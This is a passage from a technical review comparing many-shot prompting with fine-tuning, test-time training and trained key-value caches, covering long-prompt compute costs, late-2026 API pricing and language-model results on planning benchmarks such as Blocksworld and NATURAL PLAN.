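Ghosh and colleagues attribute much of the earlier disagreement to poorly matched experiments. Some comparisons that favour fine-tuning used different model sizes or numbers of examples for the two methods. Some that favour prompting trained for only one to five passes over the data, compared with up to 50 in Ghosh and colleagues' own tests. They list Bertsch and colleagues among those who found prompting better. Ghosh and colleagues' result on changed rules may not hold generally, since they found that fine-tuning carried over to new kinds of text better than prompting did on an ordinary English dataset.

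### Training a model to use examples

Fine-tuning and prompting can also work together. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, trained models on prompts that contained solved examples, then gave the models examples again at test time. Using Google's open Gemma 2 models, they compared this with each method alone on 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning problems. The table shows average accuracy. Most tasks had 150 examples in the larger set.

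| Model | Method | 30 examples | About 150 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Prompting | 37.2% | 37.6% |
| | Fine-tuning | 27.3% | 50.7% |
| | Both | 55.3% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prompting | 57.1% | 56.6% |
| | Fine-tuning | 52.8% | 69.7% |
| | Both | 68.7% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Prompting | 64.6% | 64.2% |
| | Fine-tuning | 62.6% | 72.6% |
| | Both | 72.3% | 81.8% |

Fine-tuning overtook prompting at between 30 and 150 examples on average, and often at only 10 to 100 on individual tasks. Prompting gained nothing from the additional examples, even though its reported score was the best across prompts of one to 100 examples. The larger Gemini 1.5 Pro did improve, from 72.8% to 76.6%, but the combined method brought the nine-billion-parameter model to about the same level.

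One task, like planning, requires the model to track a changing state. The model reads 20 binary digits and must write "Even" or "Odd" after each one. With 300 examples in its prompt, Gemma 2 27B got at most 2% of the sequences completely right, and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached about 20% with 100 examples. After fine-tuning on about 100 examples, Gemma got all of them right, and the combined method needed only about 30. A similar difference in Blocksworld would mean that Bohnet and colleagues' result did not depend on having 28,000 training problems. However, the models in the digit test had to answer without reasoning, and a model that can write down a running count would hardly need the examples.

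Training was less useful for translation. The combined method improved translation from English into Kurdish only slightly, and both kinds of training made translation into English slightly worse. Bornschein and colleagues suspect that the models rely on skills they already have, and that training on a few hundred sentences can disrupt those skills but can't improve them much.

The combined method does not need many-shot prompts. In a test on eight of the tasks, the first example in each prompt produced most of the gain, and accuracy levelled off or fell after about five examples. The remaining examples were more useful as training data than in the prompt.

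### A brief weight update for each task

Test-time training applies the same idea to a single new task. The model trains briefly on the task's few examples, answers, and then discards the update. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) test the method mainly on ARC, a set of puzzles. Each puzzle illustrates a hidden rule with two to seven pairs of coloured grids, and the model must apply the rule to a new grid.

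The procedure has four steps:

1. **Make practice tasks.** A program removes one example, (xⱼ, yⱼ), and asks the model to predict yⱼ from xⱼ and the remaining examples. It does this for each example in turn and also shuffles their order.
2. **Transform them.** Rotating every grid in a puzzle or swapping its colours leaves the underlying rule intact, so each practice task yields many more, up to 250 per puzzle.
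3. **Train.** The model takes a small number of training steps on these tasks, which change only a LoRA adapter made for this puzzle.
4. **Answer and vote.** The model solves several transformed versions of the real puzzle. The program reverses the transformations and picks the two most common answers, since ARC allows two attempts.

The team first fine-tuned the model on synthetic puzzles of the same kind. Test-time training then raised a one-billion-parameter Llama model's score on 80 puzzles from 5 to 29. The paper prints these figures as percentages, but its other results only make sense if 29 is the number of puzzles solved, or 36%. The model solved 11 fewer puzzles when trained on single pairs instead of practice prompts, and 16 fewer when the transformations were left out. On the full set of 400 puzzles, an eight-billion-parameter model reached 53.0%. Combined with a system that searches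 for programs, it reached 61.9%, about the average human score.

The gain on BIG-Bench Hard was smaller. With ten examples per task, ordinary prompting scored 50.5% and test-time training 57.8%. Its tasks lack the ready-made transformations that contributed more than half of the ARC score.

Renaming the blocks in Blocksworld, or the cities in a trip-planning problem, changes only the names in the solution, so ten solved problems could yield hundreds of practice tasks. Training on the renamed versions would also discourage the model from confusing a city's role in one example with its role in another. Akyürek and colleagues did not test planning. A separate round of training for every task makes sense only if the gain justifies the extra computation.

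### Compressing a prompt into a trained cache

A model can store the key and value vectors of every prompt token so that it does not have to recompute them. This key-value cache grows in proportion to the prompt's length. *Cartridges* (2025) replaces it with a much smaller cache whose contents come from training.

*Cartridges at Scale* (2026) describes the method. The model first reads the long text in pieces and writes questions and answers about each piece. A training program then compares two copies of the model on this material. One, the teacher, has the piece of text in its prompt, and the other, the student, has only the small cache Z. The program adjusts Z to minimise

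KL( p(answer | text, question) ‖ p(answer | Z, question) )

The KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero when the two are identical. The model's weights stay fixed. The resulting cache is 10 to 100 times smaller than the original, so Zheng and colleagues' prompt with 800 trips, about 355,000 tokens, would shrink to the equivalent of 3,550 to 35,500 tokens.

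The text can be longer than the context window, because the teacher needs only one piece at a time. *Cartridges* compressed a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, a language with few speakers, for a small Llama model. In the paper's tests, a trained cache worked better than a LoRA adapter, both on questions about the text and on unrelated ones.

The questions and answers are essential. According to *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026), training the cache only to predict the text works far worse than putting the text in the prompt. Producing the questions and answers also takes a lot of computation. The experiments in *Cartridges++* (2026) used more than 130,000 question–answer pairs for each of three datasets, and 640,000 for a set of 20 articles.

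Combining caches is difficult too. Pairs of separately trained caches worked together in the original experiments, but with 20 caches, accuracy on five-choice questions fell to 26.0%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Training each cache with material from other sources in context raised accuracy to 77.8%. A trained cache can also disrupt the model's responses to prompts unrelated to the compressed text. *Cartridges++* counters this by adding general data to the training, or by using a classifier to decide whether a question needs the cache.

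These experiments compress documents. Compressing planning examples would raise a further problem, because the student learns to imitate the prompted model, including its mistakes. If the model solves 40% of trip-planning problems with 800 examples in its prompt, a cache that imitates it perfectly would also solve 40%. Fine-tuning on correct plans is not limited by the prompted model's accuracy.

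### Can long prompts replace learning on the job?

The choice between prompts and weights is also part of a wider dispute about continual learning, the ability to keep learning after deployment. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) calls the lack of continual learning a huge bottleneck to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He gives the example of a human video editor who spends months learning the audience's tastes and the host's preferences. A model may pick clips from a transcript decently on its first day, but there is no comparable way to help it improve.

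Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered this argument in a February 2026 interview with Patel. He described in-context learning as a somewhat weaker and shorter-lived form of learning on the job, and said it may be enough when combined with the broad skills from training. A person would need days or weeks to read a million tokens. A programmer might need six months to learn a large codebase, while a model reads it into its context. Amodei said users of Anthropic's coding agent rarely complain that it lacks experience at their company.

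Patel replied that programming is a special case, because the code itself serves as an external memory that few other jobs have. He also objected that context windows had grown little since GPT-4 Turbo's 128,000 tokens, and that people notice models getting worse when the context is much longer. Amodei called longer contexts an engineering problem. He said a model can degrade when given longer contexts than it was trained on, and the fix is to train on longer ones and find the memory to store their caches. He added that Anthropic was also working on continual learning and had a good chance of succeeding within a year or two.

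The context length needed depends on what the context records. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that a million tokens of screenshots, taken twice a second, cover about half an hour of computer work. Eight months would take ten billion tokens. If text is enough, a day of a person's reading and thinking takes roughly 100,000 tokens, and a year takes about 35 million. A current window of a million tokens would then hold ten days.

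Epoch AI considers the approach promising but objects that much of what people learn at work is hard to put into text, that models can lose track of information well before their context window is full, and that very long contexts are expensive. It suggests that a model could use idle time to reorganise its notes, or store experience in a trained cache. It also reports that context windows were growing thirtyfold a year. That pace has not continued, since the million-token window of its example, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is still typical.

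The experiments with matched data suggest that both sides have chosen examples that suit them. A codebase is largely facts to look up and combine, which prompting did very well in Lampinen and colleagues' tests. Editing to someone's taste is more like a skill. In Bornschein and colleagues' tests of skills on Gemma models, prompting stopped improving after about 30 examples, while training continued to help. Some planning curves flattened within a few dozen examples, while others, such as those for Mini-Grid, kept rising into the hundreds of examples. All these results come from 2024 models, and none of the tests gave a model months of feedback from one person.

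Patel later argues in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI companies' training practices count against them. He says that if models will soon learn on the job, there is little point in training them to use web browsers and spreadsheets beforehand, and if they won't, AGI is not close. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz counters that once someone works out how to make an AI do a task, the problem is solved for good.

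Newer research pursues both routes. InfoQ's *Context Language Models* (2026) reports on models from Meta, MIT and the University of Washington that learn to edit their own context instead of relying on fixed rules for summarising and retrieving, with substantial gains in accuracy and efficiency. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) describes work by Jiajun Fan and colleagues on a model that chooses which of its 27 billion parameters to change. They tested it by damaging the model and letting it repair itself, and larger models did better. Repairing a known fault is a much narrower task than learning a job, because the undamaged model shows that a solution exists.

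## What a long prompt costs

Many-shot examples add computation and memory use to every query, whereas fine-tuning uses examples only during training. With a many-shot prompt, the model must process the examples before writing its first token. It then keeps their key and value vectors in memory and reads them for every token of the answer.

### Processing the prompt

A model with P weights needs about 2P operations per token, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Attention adds to this, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. Let L be the number of layers and d their width, meaning how many numbers represent a token in each layer. For each pair of tokens, every layer needs about 2d operations to compute the score and another 2d to add the earlier token's value vector to the average. A prompt of n tokens has about n²/2 pairs, so the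 total is

operations = 2Pn + 2Ldn²

Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion weights (P) and 32 layers (L) of width 4,096 (d). Attention takes as many operations as everything else when the prompt length n is P/(Ld), or about 61,000 tokens. At the model's limit of 131,072 tokens, attention takes 4.5 quadrillion operations and everything else takes 2.1 quadrillion. If a chip sustains 400 trillion operations per second, a plausible rate for Nvidia's H100, the user waits 16.5 seconds for the first token.

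Zheng and colleagues' prompt of 800 solved trips is 355,000 tokens long, which is too long for Llama 3.1. A model of the same size with a longer window would need 39 quadrillion operations to process it, which would take 97 seconds on the same chip. A prompt with five of the trips, about 2,200 tokens, would take 0.09 seconds. The long prompt has 160 times as many examples and requires over 1,000 times as much computation. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the difference in accuracy between the two was about five points.

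These figures are for standard attention. The laboratories do not publish the dimensions of their leading models, some of which may use cheaper kinds.

### Storing the prompt and reading it back

The size of the key-value cache is

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The first 2 stands for one key and one value. Llama 3.1 8B has eight key-value heads of size 128 and normally uses two bytes per number, so each token takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes. A full window takes 17 GB, slightly more than the 16 GB of weights. The 800 trips would take 47 GB.

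Memory limits how many users a chip can serve at once. An 80 GB chip has 64 GB left after loading the weights, enough for three full-window caches or more than 480 caches of 1,000 tokens each. Users whose prompts contain the same examples can share one cached copy of them.

To write one token, the model reads all its weights and the whole cache. At the H100's memory speed of 3.35 terabytes per second, reading the weights takes 4.8 milliseconds and reading a full-window cache takes another 5.1, so a full prompt roughly doubles the time per output token. For a plan of 150 tokens, that adds less than a second. The slowdown grows when many people use the chip at once, because the chip reads the weights once for everyone but has to read each different cache separately.

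### Reusing a processed prompt

A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. If 1,000 queries begin with the same 800 example trips, a provider can therefore use prompt caching: it processes the examples once, keeps their keys and values, and then processes only the new problem in each query. For a 300-token problem, this cuts the processing from 39 quadrillion operations to 0.06 quadrillion, and the wait from 97 seconds to 0.15, provided the cache is already in the chip's memory.

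Cached computation can be reused only up to the first token that differs from the earlier prompt, so a method such as GRASE-DC, which picks new examples for each problem, gets almost no benefit from caching. Golchin and colleagues tested a compromise that mixes random examples with 20 similar ones. The random examples stay the same for every query and can be cached, so the model has to process only the similar examples and the question.

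### Sparse attention over examples

In *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025) go further with DBSA, a method that selects part of a cache of examples for each query. It uses the attention pattern that Bertsch and colleagues tested, in which each block of examples can attend only to a few others. Adding examples later requires processing only one more block, and the whole collection can be larger than the context window.

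The pattern saves more as the prompt grows. When 800 trips are split into blocks of 50 and each block can attend to two earlier ones, attention work falls by 61% and total processing by about half. With 2,000 trips, attention work falls by 83%. Selecting four of the 16 blocks for a query would also reduce the cache the model reads for each output token from 47 GB to 12 GB.

These savings are theoretical, and the independent timings in *AdapShot* are much less favourable. DBSA took longer than an ordinary prompt with 256 examples on all seven tasks, and longer than one with 512 on four of them. The hardware may be part of the reason. DBSA relies on software called Flex Attention to skip the blocks that a token cannot attend to, and this may work less well on the Huawei chips that *AdapShot* used. The prompts were also much shorter than 355,000 tokens, so there was less attention computation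 to save.

### How AdapShot reuses chosen examples

*AdapShot*'s own method tries to combine a cache with a fresh choice of examples for each query:

1. **Prepare.** The model processes every example separately, and the system stores the keys and values.
2. **Rank.** When a query arrives, the system compares its query vectors with the stored keys in one layer and ranks the examples by how much attention they receive.
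3. **Probe.** The model sees the top few examples and the question, and has to say whether it is confident enough to answer. If it is too uncertain, the system adds more examples and asks again.
4. **Answer.** The system joins the caches of the chosen examples, and the model solves the problem.

Joining the caches requires a correction, because the model processed each example as if it stood at the start of the prompt. Llama and Qwen models mark a token's position by rotating its key vector through angles proportional to that position. Rotations add up, so moving an example 5,000 positions later in the prompt takes one more rotation of its stored keys. Without this correction, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B on school mathematics fell from 64.9% to 45.6%.

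*AdapShot* calls the correction lossless, which is true of the rotation. But examples processed separately do not attend to one another, so their cache differs from an ordinary prompt's. Very small blocks ruined accuracy in Bertsch and colleagues' tests, yet Qwen2.5 7B scored higher with AdapShot than with ordinary many-shot prompts on all seven tasks. It is unclear why these results disagree.

The probe is questionable too. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the one-word reply:

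H = −p(yes) log p(yes) − p(no) log p(no)

The system stops adding examples once H is low enough. But H is low whenever the model gives one reply a high probability, so the search would also stop if that reply were that it cannot answer. In the paper's worked case, the threshold is 0.65, which corresponds to a probability split of about 65 to 35 between the two replies, in either direction. The system tried 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 examples before settling on 28.

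The table shows how many times faster AdapShot was than other prompts on the same model.

| Compared with | Average speed-up | Range over seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 64 examples | 2.5× | 1.7–3.4× |
| 128 examples | 2.8× | 1.7–3.6× |
| 256 examples | 3.2× | 1.8–4.8× |
| 512 examples | 5.3× | 3.2–9.1× |
| DBSA | 4.6× | 2.6–6.3× |

Very little of this speed-up comes from reusing the cache. When the team switched reuse off, the running time on school mathematics rose only from 17.5 to 19.6 seconds. In the three tasks they tested this way, reuse cut running time by between 2.5% and 10.7%. Most of the speed-up must come from using fewer examples, or perhaps from shorter answers.

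### Prices in late 2026

Users of commercial models pay per token instead of per operation. The table combines prices from Anthropic's *Pricing*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Google's Gemini price list. The first three price columns are in dollars per million tokens, at the rates for a prompt of this length.

| Model | Input | Writing to the cache | Cached input | 355,000 tokens, uncached | 355,000 tokens, cached |
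|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 10 (5 minutes) or 16 (1 hour) | 0.20 | $2.84 | $0.07 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 10 (30 minutes) or 20 (12 hours) | 0.40 | $2.84 | $0.14 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 | 2.50 (30 minutes) or 5 (12 hours) | 0.10 | $0.71 | $0.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.00 | Storage at 4.50 per hour | 0.40 | $1.42 | $0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.625 (5 minutes) or 1 (1 hour) | 0.05 | $0.18 | $0.02 |

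According to Anthropic, a five-minute cache saves money after one reuse and a one-hour cache after two. Google charges for cache storage by the hour, and storing this prompt on Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $1.60 an hour. Each cached query saves $1.28, so caching saves money if there are at least two queries an hour.

The discount for cached input has also grown. Cached input costs a tenth of the normal price on most Claude models, but a fortieth on Fable 5.2. Google Cloud lists rates for a newer model, Gemini 4, of $4 for input and $0.20 for cached input, with a separate charge for cache writes from January 12, 2027.

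Some providers charge more per token for long prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro's input price doubles above 200,000 tokens. Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token above 100,000 tokens, and the higher price applies to the whole prompt. About 225 solved trips fit below that limit and cost one cent without caching, and adding one more raises the price to five cents. OpenAI's price table used to list double the input price and one and a half times the output price for long prompts to GPT-6 Astra, but the current table has no separate rate for them. Anthropic's other recent models cost the same per token for a 900,000-token prompt as for a 9,000-token one. With standard attention, Anthropic's own cost per token would rise with prompt length, so either shorter prompts subsidise longer ones or the models process long prompts more efficiently than standard attention would.

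### From one query to 100,000

The next table prices the 800-trip prompt on Claude Fable 5.2. It assumes that:

- the model's tokeniser also counts 355,000 tokens for the 800 examples;
- each new problem has 300 tokens and each answer 150, with no chain of thought;
- 1,000 queries arrive per hour, and the user pays for a one-hour cache write at the start of each hour;
- no batch or volume discount applies.

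| Queries | 800 examples, uncached | 800 examples, cached | 5 examples, uncached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.85 | $5.69 | $0.03 |
| 1,000 | $2,848 | $85 | $26 |
| 100,000 | $284,840 | $8,501 | $2,615 |

Caching cuts the cost of running the long prompt on 1,000 queries by 97%, but it still costs three times as much as a prompt with five examples. If Fable 5.2 gained as much from the additional examples as Gemini 1.5 Pro did, about 51 more correct plans in 1,000, each additional correct plan would cost an extra $55 without caching and $1.15 with it. This gain is illustrative, since a newer model could gain less or nothing.

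Leaving out the chain of thought also saves money. At $40 per million output tokens, 5,000 tokens of reasoning would cost $0.20 per query, almost three times as much as the cached examples.

The prices also affect whether to choose examples for each problem. On Fable 5.2, reading 800 cached trips costs the same as processing 20 new ones. A prompt with four well-chosen examples is cheaper than either, even though none of it can be reused. Adding GRASE-DC's draft call, which has ten examples, would still keep the total below 20 examples.

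### When fine-tuning becomes cheaper

OpenAI's price table lists training for GPT-4.1 at $25 per million tokens. The fine-tuned model then costs $3 per million input tokens and $0.75 for cached input. To compare the methods on one model, suppose that prompting the original GPT-4.1 costs the same per token as using the fine-tuned version. The problems and answers then cost the same either way, and only the examples make a difference. The number of queries at which the costs are equal is

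N = passes × training price / input price

Here "passes" means the number of times training goes through the examples. The number of examples cancels out because training and prompting costs both grow in proportion to it. Three passes over the 800 trips cost $26.63, the same as 3 × 25/3 = 25 uncached queries, or 100 cached ones if we ignore the charge for writing the cache.

| Price of the examples in the prompt, per million tokens | Break-even, 3 passes | Break-even, 50 passes |
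|---|---|---|
| $3.00 (GPT-4.1, uncached) | 25 queries | 417 |
| $0.75 (GPT-4.1, cached) | 100 | 1,667 |
| $0.10 (GPT-6.2 Sol, cached) | 750 | 12,500 |

The last row shows that cheap cached input can keep a long prompt competitive for thousands of queries, but it compares two different models, so it doesn't show which would plan better. A larger training set also raises the break-even point. One pass over the 28,386 Blocksworld problems that Bohnet and colleagues used would cost about $284, the price of 8,000 queries with a cached 355,000-token prompt on GPT-6.2 Sol.

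OpenAI's customers will soon lose the option of fine-tuning. OpenAI has already closed it to new users and will accept no new training jobs from January 6, 2027. It will shut down GPT-4.1 and all its fine-tuned versions on January 14, so a version trained in early December 2026 would last about six weeks.

Anyone with an open model can still train it, and a count of operations favours training even more. Training a model with P parameters takes about 6P operations per token, three times as many as reading, because it also involves calculating how to change each weight. But training can handle each example separately, which avoids comparing all 800 with one another. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, three passes over the trips take about 51 quadrillion operations, compared with 39 quadrillion to process the prompt once. Without caching, training takes less total computation from the second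 query. With a cached prompt, the model still has to attend to the examples for every new token, and training takes less total computation after about 150 queries. These figures leave out the extra memory that training needs and the work of checking the result.

### Where the examples come from

In formal domains, a planner such as Fast Downward writes the solutions, so solved examples take almost no effort to produce. Zheng and colleagues also used a program to generate their trips, drawing cities from the 48 most visited in Europe, assigning stays of two to seven days, and looking up flight connections through Google Flights.

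Examples are much more expensive when people have to write them. If an expert needs ten minutes for each one and earns $60 an hour, 800 examples cost $8,000, nearly as much as the 100,000 cached queries in the table. *AdapShot* also lists the effort of collecting and curating examples as a limitation.

A model can write the solutions if a program can check them. With the five-example prompt, Fable 5.2 costs 2.6 cents per attempt. If it solved only 34.8% of the trips, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did, each correct plan would take about three attempts, and 800 correct plans would cost about $60. The collection would consist mostly of problems that the model can already solve, although the Blocksworld results suggest that easy examples can help with harder problems.

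If a planner can produce the examples, it can usually solve the new problem too, and its plan will follow the rules. Even Trip Planning does not need a language model once the cities, stays and flights are in a database. Ten cities can be visited in 3,628,800 different orders, and an ordinary computer can check them all in seconds.

Zheng and colleagues answer that formal planning needs experts to write the domains and problems by hand, whereas people describe their plans in ordinary language. Writing these does take effort, but an expert has to write the domain only once, which may be less work than preparing hundreds of examples. A language model can also translate a request into PDDL and leave the search to a planner, as in some of the work that Zheng and colleagues cite.

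Many-shot prompts make more sense when people have solved many cases without writing down the rules. An office might have years of schedules that reflect who works well together and which meetings can move, but no domain file to give a planner. The five domains behind the planning curves are not like this, because a program generated all their problems.

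## Planning by reasoning longer, with few or no examples

Many-shot prompting uses tokens for examples, but a model can also use them to write a long chain of thought or to draft, check and revise many plans. The strongest recent planning results come from models that do this with few or no examples in the prompt. These results have also changed the debate over whether language models can plan at all.

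### The case that language models cannot plan

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) sets out the sceptical position, which co-author Subbarao Kambhampati has continued to defend. It argues that a planner must know which actions exist and what they do, and then order them so that no action undoes the conditions a later one needs. Models learn a great deal about actions from web text, but ordering them takes search, which the paper argues language models cannot do. A wedding plan or a recipe mostly tests knowledge of actions, so a model can seem to plan well if nobody checks the order strictly.

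The team tested GPT-4 and several older models on Logistics and on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. The prompts stated the rules in English, and the validator VAL checked the plans. Two disguised versions of Blocksworld replaced the usual names with misleading words or random strings. The table shows how many problems GPT-4 solved.

| Domain (number of problems) | No example | One example | One example with reasoning |
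|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (600) | 210 | 206 | 214 |
| Logistics (200) | 15 | 28 | – |
| Blocksworld, misleading words (600) | 1 | 26 | 54 |
| Blocksworld, random strings (600) | 0 | 12 | – |

A classical planner solves the disguised problems exactly as it solves the originals. GPT-4 solved about a third of the originals and almost none of the disguised ones, as one would expect from a model that relies on familiar words. The often-quoted average of about 12% seems to count the disguised versions as separate domains.

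The other evidence for pattern matching is weaker. Instruct-GPT3 became less accurate on problems it had solved when the team changed the example in the prompt. But the team had picked these problems because the model solved them, so its score could only fall. GPT-3 solved just 122 of the 600 problems after fine-tuning on 1,000, but Gemini 1.0 S later reached 96% on a similar test after training on about 28,000.

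Valmeekam and colleagues found that the models' flawed plans were still useful as starting points for LPG, a classical planner that repairs faulty plans. LPG needed fewer search steps when it started from a model's plan than from an empty or random one. GPT-4 also corrected some of its own plans when given the errors VAL had detected.

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, measured the effect of names more carefully. They gave Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model from 2024, the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, replacing more of the names with meaningless tokens each time. The model solved 27 problems with the original names, 19 with half of them replaced and 16 with all of them replaced. It always attempted a plan, but more of its actions were malformed or broke the rules, so some of the drop could come from trouble copying strange names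 correctly. The 16 successes show that the model could plan a little without help from the vocabulary.

### Tree search and debate on a small model

A program can direct the search for a model that cannot search while it writes. In tree-of-thought prompting, the model proposes several next steps, rates the partial plans and continues from the best. Monte Carlo tree search also has the model predict the state after each step, and it explores branches that have done well more often. In a debate, several copies of the model answer the question, read one another's answers and revise their own.

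Bohnet and colleagues tried all three on Calendar Scheduling and Trip Planning in 2024. They identify the model as Gemma 2 27B in the main text but as Gemini 1.0 M in the appendix. They report that this small model fails outright on Calendar Scheduling without such help. With one example, it scored 29% using tree-of-thought and 28% using Monte Carlo search, compared with 19% for GPT-4 Turbo without search. With ten examples, it scored only 31% and 36% respectively, about half of GPT-4 Turbo's 71%. On Trip Planning, all the larger models did better than the small one after four examples.

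Debate worked about as well as Monte Carlo search on both tasks, although it doesn't search a tree. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that considering several solutions may matter more than how they are explored. However, the searches were limited to five steps and three options per step. If each step adds one city, they could not finish planning a trip with six or more cities.

### Evolving a trip plan

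*Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) reports far better results from a much larger search called Mind Evolution, which improves a population of plans over several generations. The model drafts several itineraries. A program scores each one and describes its faults in words, such as a missing flight or a stay of the wrong length. The model then analyses the faults as a critic and rewrites the plan as an author.

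For the next generation, the program picks up to five earlier plans for the model to combine. Better plans have a higher chance of selection. In its simplest form, the rule for a plan with score fᵢ is

P(plan i) = exp(fᵢ) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(fₙ))

A perfect plan scores 0, and each fault lowers the score. A plan at −1 is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to be picked as one at −3. Weak plans are still picked occasionally, in case they contain a useful part. The program develops four populations separately and copies the best plans from each to the others. It stops when it finds a valid plan or after about 800 candidates.

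The table gives results for 320 Trip Planning problems. All the methods use Gemini 1.5 Flash except the one marked o1-preview. Calls, tokens and costs are averages per problem, and costs are based on October 2024 prices.

| Method | Solved | Model calls | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 20.6% | 1 | 2,000 | 1,000 | Under $0.001 |
| One answer, o1-preview | 36.2% | 1 | 2,000 | 8,000 | $0.53 |
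| Up to 800 independent answers | 77.2% | 274 | 610,000 | 180,000 | $0.10 |
| Ten drafts, revised repeatedly | 74.4% | 391 | 41.6 million | 380,000 | $3.23 |
| Mind Evolution | 96.2% | 168 | 1.48 million | 190,000 | $0.17 |

When Gemini 1.5 Pro took over the 12 problems that Flash had failed, it solved them all.

Independent answers show why the revisions matter. If every attempt had the same chance p of success on every problem, n attempts would solve a share of

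1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Up to 800 attempts left 23% of the problems unsolved. If every attempt had a 20.6% chance of success, 20 attempts would have solved 99% of them, so on many trips Flash must have had almost no chance of finding the answer by luck. Feedback seems to let Flash solve these. On TravelPlanner, a related benchmark, Mind Evolution solved 95.6% of the problems, but only 46.1% without the critic, the written feedback and two smaller components.

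An average search uses about four times as many input tokens as the prompt with 800 solved trips. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 39.9% with that prompt, but the comparison is unfair because the model had only one attempt and no program to check its plan. A fair comparison would let the model with 800 examples try again until the checker accepted its plan.

The checker is also the method's main limitation. Lee and colleagues left out Calendar Scheduling because a program can solve it by trying every slot, but a program can solve Trip Planning in much the same way. They make a better case for the method with StegPoet, a task they invented, because a program can check the result but would struggle to write it. The model has to hide a sequence of numbers in a poem or story. Flash solved none of 101 StegPoet problems when it gave one answer to each, and 46.5% with Mind Evolution.

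### Newer models on NATURAL PLAN

La Malfa and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash now does as well on Trip Planning with a single answer and no checker. They also tested Meeting Planning, the third task in NATURAL PLAN, in which a traveller tries to meet as many friends as possible in different parts of a city. GPT-5.4 scored 85.3% and Gemini 3 Flash 84.4%, compared with 44.2% for o1-preview in the tests by Lee and colleagues. La Malfa and colleagues call the benchmark saturated.

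Small differences between such scores mean little. When GPT-5-mini judged the same GPT-5.4 Meeting Planning answers three times, the score varied by 12 percentage points.

The stored answers cause further errors. *RunAgent* (2026) describes a system that has GPT-4o carry out a written plan step by step. On Calendar Scheduling, 188 of its answers did not match the stored ones, but 51 of these proved correct when checked manually. Counting those as correct raised its accuracy from 81.1% to 86.2%. A model that scores in the low nineties by exact match may therefore be making few real mistakes.

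How much a model loses this way depends on which valid slot it prefers. Hou and Tang (2026) found in *Many Solutions, One Answer* that models tend to choose the earliest, which is also the stored answer in the sample problem with Harold and Patrick.

### 360 new planning tasks

Classical planning took longer to improve. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested nine models on 93 problems from past planning competitions. The two best, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, each solved 63.4%. The planner Fast Downward solved all but two problems within ten minutes each. The models did well on problems about blocks and elevators but poorly on mixing drinks and tidying a house, where a robot can hold few things at once. The models may have solved some problems from memory, since the problems date from 2000 to 2014.

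Corrêa and colleagues avoided this by generating 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Many are very large, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. Each model had one attempt per task, without tools, and VAL checked the plan. The two examples in the prompt came from Logistics and from Gripper, a domain in which a robot carries balls between rooms. They showed what a plan looks like but not how to solve a task in the domain being tested.

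For comparison, the team ran three classical planners with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Scorpion Maidu, a winner at the 2023 competition, did best. The table shows the number of tasks solved out of 45, with the results on disguised tasks in the last two columns.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5, disguised | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
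| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 34 | 12 | 31 |
| Childsnack (serve sandwiches, mind allergies) | 23 | 38 | 44 | 33 | 40 |
| Floortile (paint tiles in a pattern) | 21 | 10 | 25 | 3 | 18 |
| Miconic (run an elevator) | 45 | 35 | 36 | 28 | 35 |
| Rovers (collect samples and images) | 31 | 14 | 16 | 10 | 15 |
| Sokoban (push boxes into place) | 22 | 15 | 15 | 7 | 14 |
| Spanner (fetch tools, tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 45 | 38 | 44 |
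| Transport (deliver packages) | 33 | 27 | 30 | 21 | 34 |
| **Total out of 360** | **234** | **205** | **245** | **152** | **231** |

GPT-3.5 solved none of the standard tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 20. DeepSeek-R1 solved 157, Gemini 2.5 Pro 161 and Gemini 3 Pro 233.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than the planner Scorpion Maidu, which is best treated as a tie. The domain totals imply that on at least 79 tasks, one succeeded and the other failed, so the difference has a standard error of at least √79, or about nine tasks. Gemini's lead also depends on Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same pattern of actions. In the other six domains, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 tasks and Gemini 156. Choosing the better of the two in each domain would solve 279 tasks, so they complement each other well.

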